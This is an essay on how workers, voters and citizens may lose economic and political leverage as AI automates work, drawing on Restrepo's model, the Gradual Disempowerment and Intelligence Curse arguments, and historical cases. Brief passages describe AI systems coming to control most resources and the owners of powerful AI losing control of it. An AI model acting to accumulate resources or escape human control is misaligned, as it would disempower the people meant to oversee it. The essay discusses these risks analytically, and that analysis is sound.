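Religious leaders cannot withdraw workers from AI companies, but they can reach a very large public. In 2020 the Vatican launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which Microsoft and IBM signed. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note published in January 2025, warned that AI can strip workers of their skills and put them under automated surveillance, and said that technology should not increasingly replace human work. Pope Leo XIV, elected that May, told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour,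 and that he had chosen his name partly in memory of Leo XIII, who wrote about the condition of workers in the industrial revolution.

It is hard to show that these appeals made a company stop doing anything or led to a law. The Rome Call commits its signatories to AI whose *sole* aim is not higher profit or the gradual replacement of workers, so a company can replace many workers and still claim another aim. The Call also has no inspectors or penalties, so companies risked little by signing it.

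This may be too short a test, since the religious campaign against British slavery took decades. Leo XIII appealed to employers' consciences, but his letter *Rerum Novarum* (1891) also defended workers' right to form associations and called for laws to protect workers. If the present pope's words change anything, it will more likely be by influencing Catholic unions, parties and voters than by persuading Microsoft's directors.

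Secular appeals without any means of pressure have fared no better. In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading company paused.

### Why companies gave way

Sincere belief probably explains part of Anthropic's delay. Amodei was working on AI risk as early as 2016, years before he helped to found Anthropic, and he announced the delay before anyone could force it on him. But his beliefs also limit him to sacrifices that keep the company in the race. He regards stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he thinks it is safer to compete than to drop out.

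When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice soon afterwards. The method doesn't depend on rivals believing in the practice, because they are responding to the loss of scarce staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but suspects that some recruits name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. If so, rivals may be overestimating how much the practice matters to the people they want to hire, though the pressure would still work until they noticed.

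Concern for reputation better explains OpenAI's response to the boycott, since the company acted within days and addressed the most damaging complaint. Google's retreat from Maven is consistent with both fear of losing staff and fear of bad publicity, and the contract was small enough to give up easily.

Fear of regulation is a weaker explanation. Google faced no threat of a law on military AI in 2018. Anthropic does face possible legislation, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post found it suspicious that the delay would end around when the new Congress met. But Amodei is asking for a law that would let the government block dangerous models, and he wants to leave states free to pass stricter rules. A company trying only to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for that. Anthropic might still prefer a law that forces its rivals to accept burdens it has already taken on.

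### How long will staff be hard to replace?

AI companies' employees have shown that they can use their leverage effectively. When OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. They were defending Altman, and many also stood to lose money if the company collapsed. No comparable number has threatened to resign over safety.

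That power depends on the company needing its people, and AI is starting to do some of their work. METR, which Anthropic allowed to examine internal data and interview staff, estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The researchers thought much of the increase came from AI. The promise to keep new models away from AI research for 14 days also suggests that AI is contributing, because waiting would not slow the research if the models were little help.

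Automating AI research may at first increase the leverage of the researchers who remain, as shipping containers did for dockworkers. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 units of progress a year with its researchers and none without them. If AI doubles the laboratory's output but still needs the researchers, the laboratory loses 200 units in a year-long walkout instead of 100. If AI can later produce 180 of the 200 units by itself, the laboratory loses only 20 in the same walkout.

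The companies have not reached that point. Amodei writes that AI cannot yet build its successor without human help, but may be able to in the near future. Employees who want more than promises therefore have reason to press soon for safeguards that would last after the companies stop needing their work. One example is outside evaluators with access to the company's work, if a law or contract prevents the company from dismissing them.

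## If AI could do nearly all work

Under full automation, machines could do all economically important work without people, so nobody could win a concession by refusing to work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argue that most people would then lose their influence and possibly their livelihoods.

### The argument in four steps

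The two works share an argument with four steps:

1. The powerful provide for ordinary people because they need their work, taxes and military service, or because they fear their votes and revolts.
2. AI ends the need.
3. AI surveillance and weapons end the fear.
4. The powerful therefore stop providing.

Drago and Laine focus on the incentives of governments and companies. For example, a state that earns nothing from educated workers has no financial reason to pay for schools, even if parents still prefer human teachers.

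Kulveit and colleagues think the same thing could happen even if nobody wanted it. Companies that keep people in charge would lose business to companies that hand decisions to AI, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. The winners could then use their money to change laws and public opinion in their favour. In this account, AI systems themselves might end up controlling most resources.

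They also distinguish two outcomes that step 4 treats as one. In the milder one, people live comfortably but have little say over anything important. In the worse one, they struggle to obtain food and energy in a very rich economy. The argument could be right that people would lose power even if it is wrong that they would struggle to meet their basic needs.

Step 1 is too strong. The Intelligence Curse says that powerful actors do not care about people "out of the goodness of their heart". Yet Britain bore large losses for decades to end the enslavement of people who could neither help nor threaten most Britons. The argument can still work with the weaker premise that need and fear explain most of what the powerful provide. Oil states fit this premise. Rulers in Oman and Equatorial Guinea both needed little from their people, but Oman's rulers feared a revolt and built schools, while Equatorial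 Guinea's neglected the population.

### What a general strike would cost

Step 2 has the best-developed theory behind it. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power ("compute"). Restrepo is a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic.

In the model, the economy can keep growing without more "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or the arts, but not without more "bottleneck" work, which might include producing energy, delivering goods and doing science. Compute keeps increasing but the number of people does not, so any bottleneck task that only people did would eventually hold back growth. Restrepo proves that computers therefore end up doing at least part of every bottleneck task.

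Full automation changes how people and machines combine in production. Before it, each makes the other more productive. In a simple model, output is the square root of the product of labour and compute. If half the workers walk out, output falls by 29%, and if all of them do, it falls to zero, however many computers there are.

Once computers can do all the bottleneck work, a worker's contribution is only the compute that the worker saves. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes five units of compute, that hour is worth five units. Output then becomes a sum:

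Y = A(Q + H)

Output is Y = A(Q + H), where Q is machine compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human work, and A is the output from each unit of compute. A general strike removes only H, so it reduces output by the share H / (Q + H).

Restrepo's full formula has another term for supplementary work that people still do. That work cannot be worth more than the compute needed to replace it, because otherwise somebody would automate it. Including it in H therefore gives an upper limit on what a strike could cost.

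Estimates of the human brain's computing power run from about 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the higher figure, eight billion people together perform 8 × 10²⁷ operations a second. This total overstates the strikers' computing power because it counts every child and pensioner as a worker.

| Machine compute (operations a second) | Cost of a general strike, at 10¹⁸ per person | Cost of a general strike, at 10¹⁶ per person |
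|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²⁷ | 50% of output | 1% |
| 10²⁹ | 7.4% | 0.08% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.8% | 0.008% |

The world's computing capacity is far below these totals. Restrepo puts it at about 10²¹, so reaching 8 × 10²⁷ would take about 23 doublings. Capacity rose a thousandfold between 2007 and roughly 2023, and at that pace 23 doublings would take nearly 40 years. But Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) write in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that the compute devoted to leading AI models is doubling every six months. If all compute grew that fast, 23 doublings would take less than 12 years.

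Estimates of how fast the brain works are also a poor guide to H, which depends on how much compute an AI needs to do a person's job. Better algorithms reduce that amount. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, according to Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo. Workers could therefore lose their leverage long before computers match the computing power of eight billion brains.

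The formula also applies only after computers can do all the essential work. Until then, a few people with an essential skill could still halt much of the economy. borretti.me's *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* cites France, where services make up about 80% of the economy but strikes in the rest can paralyse the country. On this view, office workers owe some of their political influence to lorry drivers and dockworkers. The essay admits that this idea is hard to test, because it predicts no loss of democracy until machines have replaced the last essential workers.

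Restrepo's account of the transition suggests that this could happen abruptly. If compute is scarce, automation spreads gradually and wages adjust smoothly, but if compute is plentiful and companies are waiting for better algorithms, workers with a skill that AI still lacks can earn very high wages, which drop suddenly when AI acquires it. Leverage could likewise grow for a shrinking group of workers, as it did on the docks, and then disappear.

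### Better paid and less powerful?

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of national income falls towards zero, but total wages end up at least as high as before AI. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market they would not, as a group, earn less than that. If this is right, people could be better paid than today but have almost no economic leverage.

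Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, but today's workers already use machines and could lose from further automation. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. The owners of AI companies might also gain enough political power to change the rules, and workers might then not be paid the market value of their work.

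A zone without AI would have to outbid AI companies for land and energy. Restrepo replies that even then, combined income from wages and land would rise, and that "we own these other factors". But many people own no land, and they could lose while landowners gain.

Thompson and colleagues also question the model's assumptions. Some work may lose its value if a machine does it, as in sport. Rare minerals may limit growth however much compute there is. Chips have been improving more slowly, and some tasks may stay cheaper for people to do. One study of computer vision estimated that it would pay to keep employing people in many jobs for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

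Few of these points would restore workers' leverage. Athletes might keep their jobs, but the economy would keep growing even if they went on strike. Similarly, according to borretti.me, nothing much would happen if all the world's podcasters stopped work. Scarce minerals would give leverage to whoever owned the mines. Slow automation would help most, because it would give people more time to use the leverage they have.

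### When governments no longer need taxpayers

Governments need workers for revenue as well as output. Taxes on employment provided just over 67% of American government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British revenue, according to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*. Corporate taxes provided an average of only 11.5% of revenue across the mostly rich countries of the OECD in 2022. If wages collapsed, governments would have to raise far more from companies and their owners, just as more people needed support.

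If AI did nearly all work, a government could pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the government for money, whereas today governments depend on citizens for money, which has helped to keep governments accountable. Dorrell adds that a government financed by a few AI companies might pay more attention to them than to voters.

This is a reason to design the payments carefully, but a weak reason to refuse them, because people without wages or public support would have even less influence. A payment that the law guarantees to everyone gives officials less control over individuals than one they can withhold from critics.

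### Soldiers and the vote

Step 3 concerns fear. Kulveit and colleagues note that soldiers and police restrain governments. A government that mistreats the people it recruits from may face a coup, and individual soldiers may refuse orders. Autonomous weapons could remove both restraints, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grow.

Military technology has changed the value of ordinary people before. Drago and Laine give the example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite could afford bronze weapons. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and economic inequality fell.

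Mass armies provide a more recent test. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage collected data on thirteen great powers at war between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, an army of millions would soon have starved, because soldiers had to live largely off the surrounding land. In 1859 France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war. After that year, the share of the population that great powers mobilised was on average 2.1 percentage points higher. The share had averaged 1.6% in the eighteenth century, so it more than doubled.

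After 1970, as effective cruise missiles became available, it fell by about two points. This evidence is weaker because great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the apparent effect of cruise missiles disappears if the analysis leaves out both world wars.

Rulers who needed mass armies seem to have offered more in return. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that elites began to provide public goods and take less for themselves so that people would accept the burden of war. Onorato and colleagues cite other research linking mass warfare to more progressive taxes and the growth of the welfare state.

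The link with the vote is plausible but harder to establish. *Martial origins of democracy*, by Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, describes one theory that people accept conscription as legitimate only if they can vote. Few European countries that fought in the First World War had universal male suffrage beforehand. According to 1914-1918-online's *Governments, Parliaments and Parties*, some governments promised or introduced reforms to keep the support of parties that represented the lower classes. Onorato and colleagues find that democracies mobilised a larger share of their people, but this could be because voting rights made recruitment easier. Sweden stayed out of the war and still conceded full male suffrage in 1918, so military service cannot have been the only route to the vote.

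Since 1970, the United States, Britain and France have come to need far fewer soldiers, but none of them has taken the vote away from the people it no longer needed in the army, even though the need for soldiers probably helped to create voting rights. This counts against a simple version of the argument that people lose their rights when the state stops needing them. But these governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers, and under full automation they would not.

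### Why crowds can bring down governments

People without jobs or votes can still protest in large numbers. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) counts 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence for a territory. Of those that had ended, about 51% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

Chenoweth argues that nonviolent campaigns attract more people from more parts of society, so some of the government's supporters are more likely to desert it. Serbian security forces refused orders to shoot demonstrators in 2000. White business owners in South Africa turned against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. In Sudan in 2019, unions and professional associations stopped cooperating with the regime.

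Full automation would weaken each of these mechanisms. A government with armed drones would not have to rely on soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. A company without workers cannot face a strike, and a government that runs its offices with AI does not need professional associations to cooperate.

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has already fallen, from 65% in the 1990s to under 34% since 2010. Chenoweth blames changes in the movements more than better surveillance, but accepts that governments may have learned to infiltrate and divide their opponents. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Recent movements have also relied too much on demonstrations and too little on general strikes and mass disobedience.

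These figures end in 2019, so they are little evidence of what today's AI can do for a police force. Chenoweth's diagnosis is also worrying because, if movements fail by demonstrating when they should strike, full automation would leave them with demonstrations, the weaker tactic.

Step 3 also assumes that weapons would obey whoever was in power, but that depends partly on how people design them. Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars have proposed building AI agents that obey the law, which could replace some of the restraint that soldiers now provide. A ruler might also hesitate to depend entirely on machines. A writer at borretti.me expects the few people who command powerful AI to lose control of it eventually, and a ruler who shared that fear would have a selfish reason to keep human soldiers.

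### Pensioners and children

Rich countries already provide for many people who do not work. Pensioners can vote, the law entitles them to payments, and most have relatives who care what happens to them. An article on borretti.me describes several ways its own prediction could fail, and argues that the most likely is that institutions simply carry on. It points out that older people are the most powerful group in Western countries even though many have no jobs.

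But pensioners live among workers who are related to them and expect to grow old themselves. Governments also have a financial reason to educate children, who will become workers. People with severe lifelong disabilities are better evidence for the reply, because many will never repay what they receive. The support they get shows that decency, family ties and law can protect people who offer no economic return. But they are a minority, and the majority that supports them still has leverage. Full automation would make almost everyone dependent at once.

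People without jobs could still vote, but their votes would matter only if officials, police officers and judges carried out what voters decided. If machines did that work, the enforcement of laws would depend on who controlled the machines.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) suggest one way to apply law to AI agents. Each agent would act through an "algorithmic corporation", run by AI and owned by identifiable people, which a court could fine. The AI systems running the corporation would need its money and compute for their own goals, so the threat of a fine would give them a reason to obey the law even if they did not care about it. This might work well against ordinary fraud, but it would not help against someone who controlled the machines that enforced the court's orders.

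Elections could also continue but become less meaningful. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who depend on AI to recommend, draft and explain laws. Citizens could still vote them out, but might not be able to tell whether their replacements were making the decisions either.

### When generosity is cheap

Full automation could make society so rich that providing for everyone would cost very little. If output grew a hundredfold and the population stayed the same, giving everyone today's average income would take 1% of output. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain gave up a larger share than that each year in its campaign against slavery. Some economists think AI could raise growth to 20–30% a year, which would increase output a hundredfold in about 18 to 25 years.

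Only some of the owners would have to be generous. If those who controlled a tenth of output gave away a tenth of their share, that would be enough. Moral argument might therefore achieve more than it has in the past, when the powerful had to give up things they would miss.

Drago and Laine argue in The Intelligence Curse that neither competition nor greed has an "intrinsic stopping point". A state or company racing a rival can always spend another billion on computers or weapons, so it might see any payment to people who contribute nothing as a step towards losing.

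This objection is stronger the larger the payment. Suppose two rivals reinvest all their output and grow by 30% a year. If one of them gives away 1% of its output, its growth falls to 29.7%, and after 20 years it is about 5% smaller than the other. If it gives away 10%, it is 37% smaller. Most rivals could survive a 5% gap, unless a small lead were decisive, but a 37% gap might be fatal.

The most dangerous period may therefore come early. Workers may already have lost most of their leverage by the time output has doubled, when giving everyone today's average income would still take half of it.

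Prices are another problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies would compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. If that competition drove up prices, today's average income might no longer pay for a home and food, even if entertainment and medical advice had become very cheap.

A country's wealth does not guarantee that its people will benefit from it, as Equatorial Guinea shows. Even a generous owner could stop giving or leave everything to an heir who would not share it.

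### Owning the machines

People would not need the generosity of machine owners if they owned the machines themselves. Growiec and colleagues compare proposals for an economy in which AI can do all essential work. They conclude that only policies that spread the income from physical capital, such as computers and robots, can bring a lasting reduction in inequality. One such policy is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the capital itself. Another is a basic income that the government funds by taxing capital and increases as capital income grows.

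Ownership is currently very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. Wages spread income fairly widely because each person can sell only their own labour, but one person can own any number of computers.

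Taxing capital has drawbacks too. Economists at the International Monetary Fund modelled a 15% tax on capital income in Britain and found that households together lost more than twice as much income as the tax raised, although many still ended up better off. Companies may also move abroad, and countries without leading AI companies have less to tax. Growiec and colleagues observe that inequality within a country is the same whether the profits go to foreigners or to AI systems that nobody controls.

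Ownership is more secure than charity because the owner has a right to the income. But courts must enforce that right, and it does not by itself give the owner leverage. A small shareholder in an AI company who objects to a policy can only sell, whereas a worker can refuse to work.

A different kind of ownership might restore something like the strike. Suppose citizens controlled equal shares of half the country's compute and companies had to rent it from them. By acting together, citizens could withhold half of the country's machine output, as much as a general strike would stop in the first row of the table. They would need to be able to switch the machines off in practice, and they would have the same trouble organising as any other movement, but their leverage would not depend on their work being needed.

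### Acting while people are still needed

People still have most of the leverage that full automation would remove, which suggests using it now to win rights that would bind the powerful later. For this reason, Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass their proposed tax on AI use while those governments still have reasons to care about citizens. Drago and Laine point to Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, but doubt that many countries could copy it quickly.

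Early action may also meet less resistance from owners, because a tax on income that hardly exists yet takes little from anyone today. But the people who expect to earn that income can see this too, and some of them already spend heavily on elections.

People have the most leverage before they have lost anything, when few of them see a reason to use it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks they may still act in time. He criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In his view, the expectation of powerful AI could cause conflict and sudden political change before the technology itself does. Recent strikes, ballot measures and petitions support his view that there would be opposition. They are weaker evidence that it will win lasting rights, since most of what people have won so far is delay,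 compensation or rules that expire.

Waiting could make reform harder. In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) describe a vicious circle in which inequality gives the rich more political influence, which weakens democracy, and the weakened democracy then does less about inequality. They recommend stronger unions, limits on the influence of money in politics, and taxes that do not favour machines over workers. Drago and Laine also want inventors to build technology that keeps people economically useful. That could prolong people's leverage. In Restrepo's model, however, it could not preserve that leverage indefinitely, because compute keeps growing and the number of people does not.

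Rights that people win now would face the same commitment problem as handouts did before workers had the vote. The powerful could promise people an income, then cancel it once nobody could make them pay. The vote itself can also be taken away, as it was from millions of French voters in 1850.

If full automation permanently removed most kinds of leverage, a right that lapsed might never return. Some rights have revived after long neglect, including those that the American constitution promised Black citizens in the 1860s, but the civil rights movement that revived them could organise boycotts, hold mass protests and win over voters elsewhere.

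The powerful might have their own reason to preserve the law. An AI company's owners need courts to protect them from one another and from the government, since a ruler who can cancel every citizen's dividend can probably seize a billionaire's company as well. Even so, owners could keep the law's protection for themselves. Before 1832, courts and Parliament protected British property owners well, while most of the population had no vote.

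The most durable rights would therefore give many people control over something the powerful could not easily do without or take back. Examples are a veto over the use of automated weapons, divided among several independent institutions, or direct control of part of the country's compute. Promises of money are easier to obtain but also easier to break. Pacific dockworkers gave up control over automation in exchange for money in 1960, and their union has struggled to regain it ever since.
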